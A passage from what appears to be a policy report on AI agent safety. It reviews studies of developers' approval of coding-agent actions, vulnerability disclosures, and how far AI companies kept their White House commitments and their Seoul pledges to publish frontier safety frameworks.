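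*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the most useful academic survey, suggests that knowing about a danger may not make developers more careful. It surveyed 201 developers who use coding agents, of whom 147 (73%) had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, such as passwords left in generated code. Those 147 were no more careful than the others when an agent asked for approval, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. The pattern was similar among the 65 developers who worked on systems that could injure people or cause other serious harm.

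Developers who worried more were somewhat more likely to remove private details before giving text to an agent, but their level of worry was unrelated to their use of safeguards. These developers used agents but did not necessarily build them, and hearing about an incident is different from being told how to prevent it. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that raising awareness, the main aim of OWASP's web list, will by itself change how people supervise agents.

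Guidance can also be hard to follow, even for developers who take it seriously. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) analysed security problems reported by developers of AI projects. OWASP advises developers to vet models and data before using them, but the researchers found that this isn't always easy, because developers usually can't see how a model works internally.

There is little public evidence of a team changing an agent product because of a framework. The clearest candidate is GoDaddy's reported use of OWASP's proposal for naming agents, but this doesn't show that any product became safer. The documented security fixes came after people contacted the developers directly. The developer of the document search server released a patch after Padilla reported the SQL injection flaw, and the browser tool's maker changed its upload code after hearing from Zha and colleagues.

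Vulnerability reports may look more influential than checklists partly because their effects are more visible in the public record. A developer who fixes a reported flaw usually publishes a notice, but one who reads OWASP's list and removes an unnecessary permission before release has no reason to announce it.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

AI companies have also made public safety promises, which outsiders have checked more closely than CISA's Secure by Design pledge. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against public evidence up to the end of 2024.

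The average company met 53% of the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The commitments were often vague. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on almost a quarter before discussing their answers.

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped sell the product. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway as advertising. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a US government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an agreement to share information directly with the government.

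Protecting models from theft had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies had published no evidence of it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Each company could meet three criteria, 11 companies met none, and the best three met two each, so the average can't exceed 21%. A 17% average fits if the other two companies met one each.) Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for this low score, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. It is a weaker excuse for the 34% average on rewards for people who report flaws, since a reward that nobody knows about can't attract reports.

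The study can't show how much the promises changed what companies do, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group included the largest AI developers, which already had safety teams and published more. Their higher scores may reflect those existing practices rather than the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise on what they changed because of it.

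At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies each agreed to publish a framework explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. By November 2025, eight still hadn't done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. A bigger problem was that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. For some of the 15 agents in the Index with a safety framework, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the framework is a document of this kind. A buyer still has to read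 the developer's framework to learn whether it includes any commitments about the agent.
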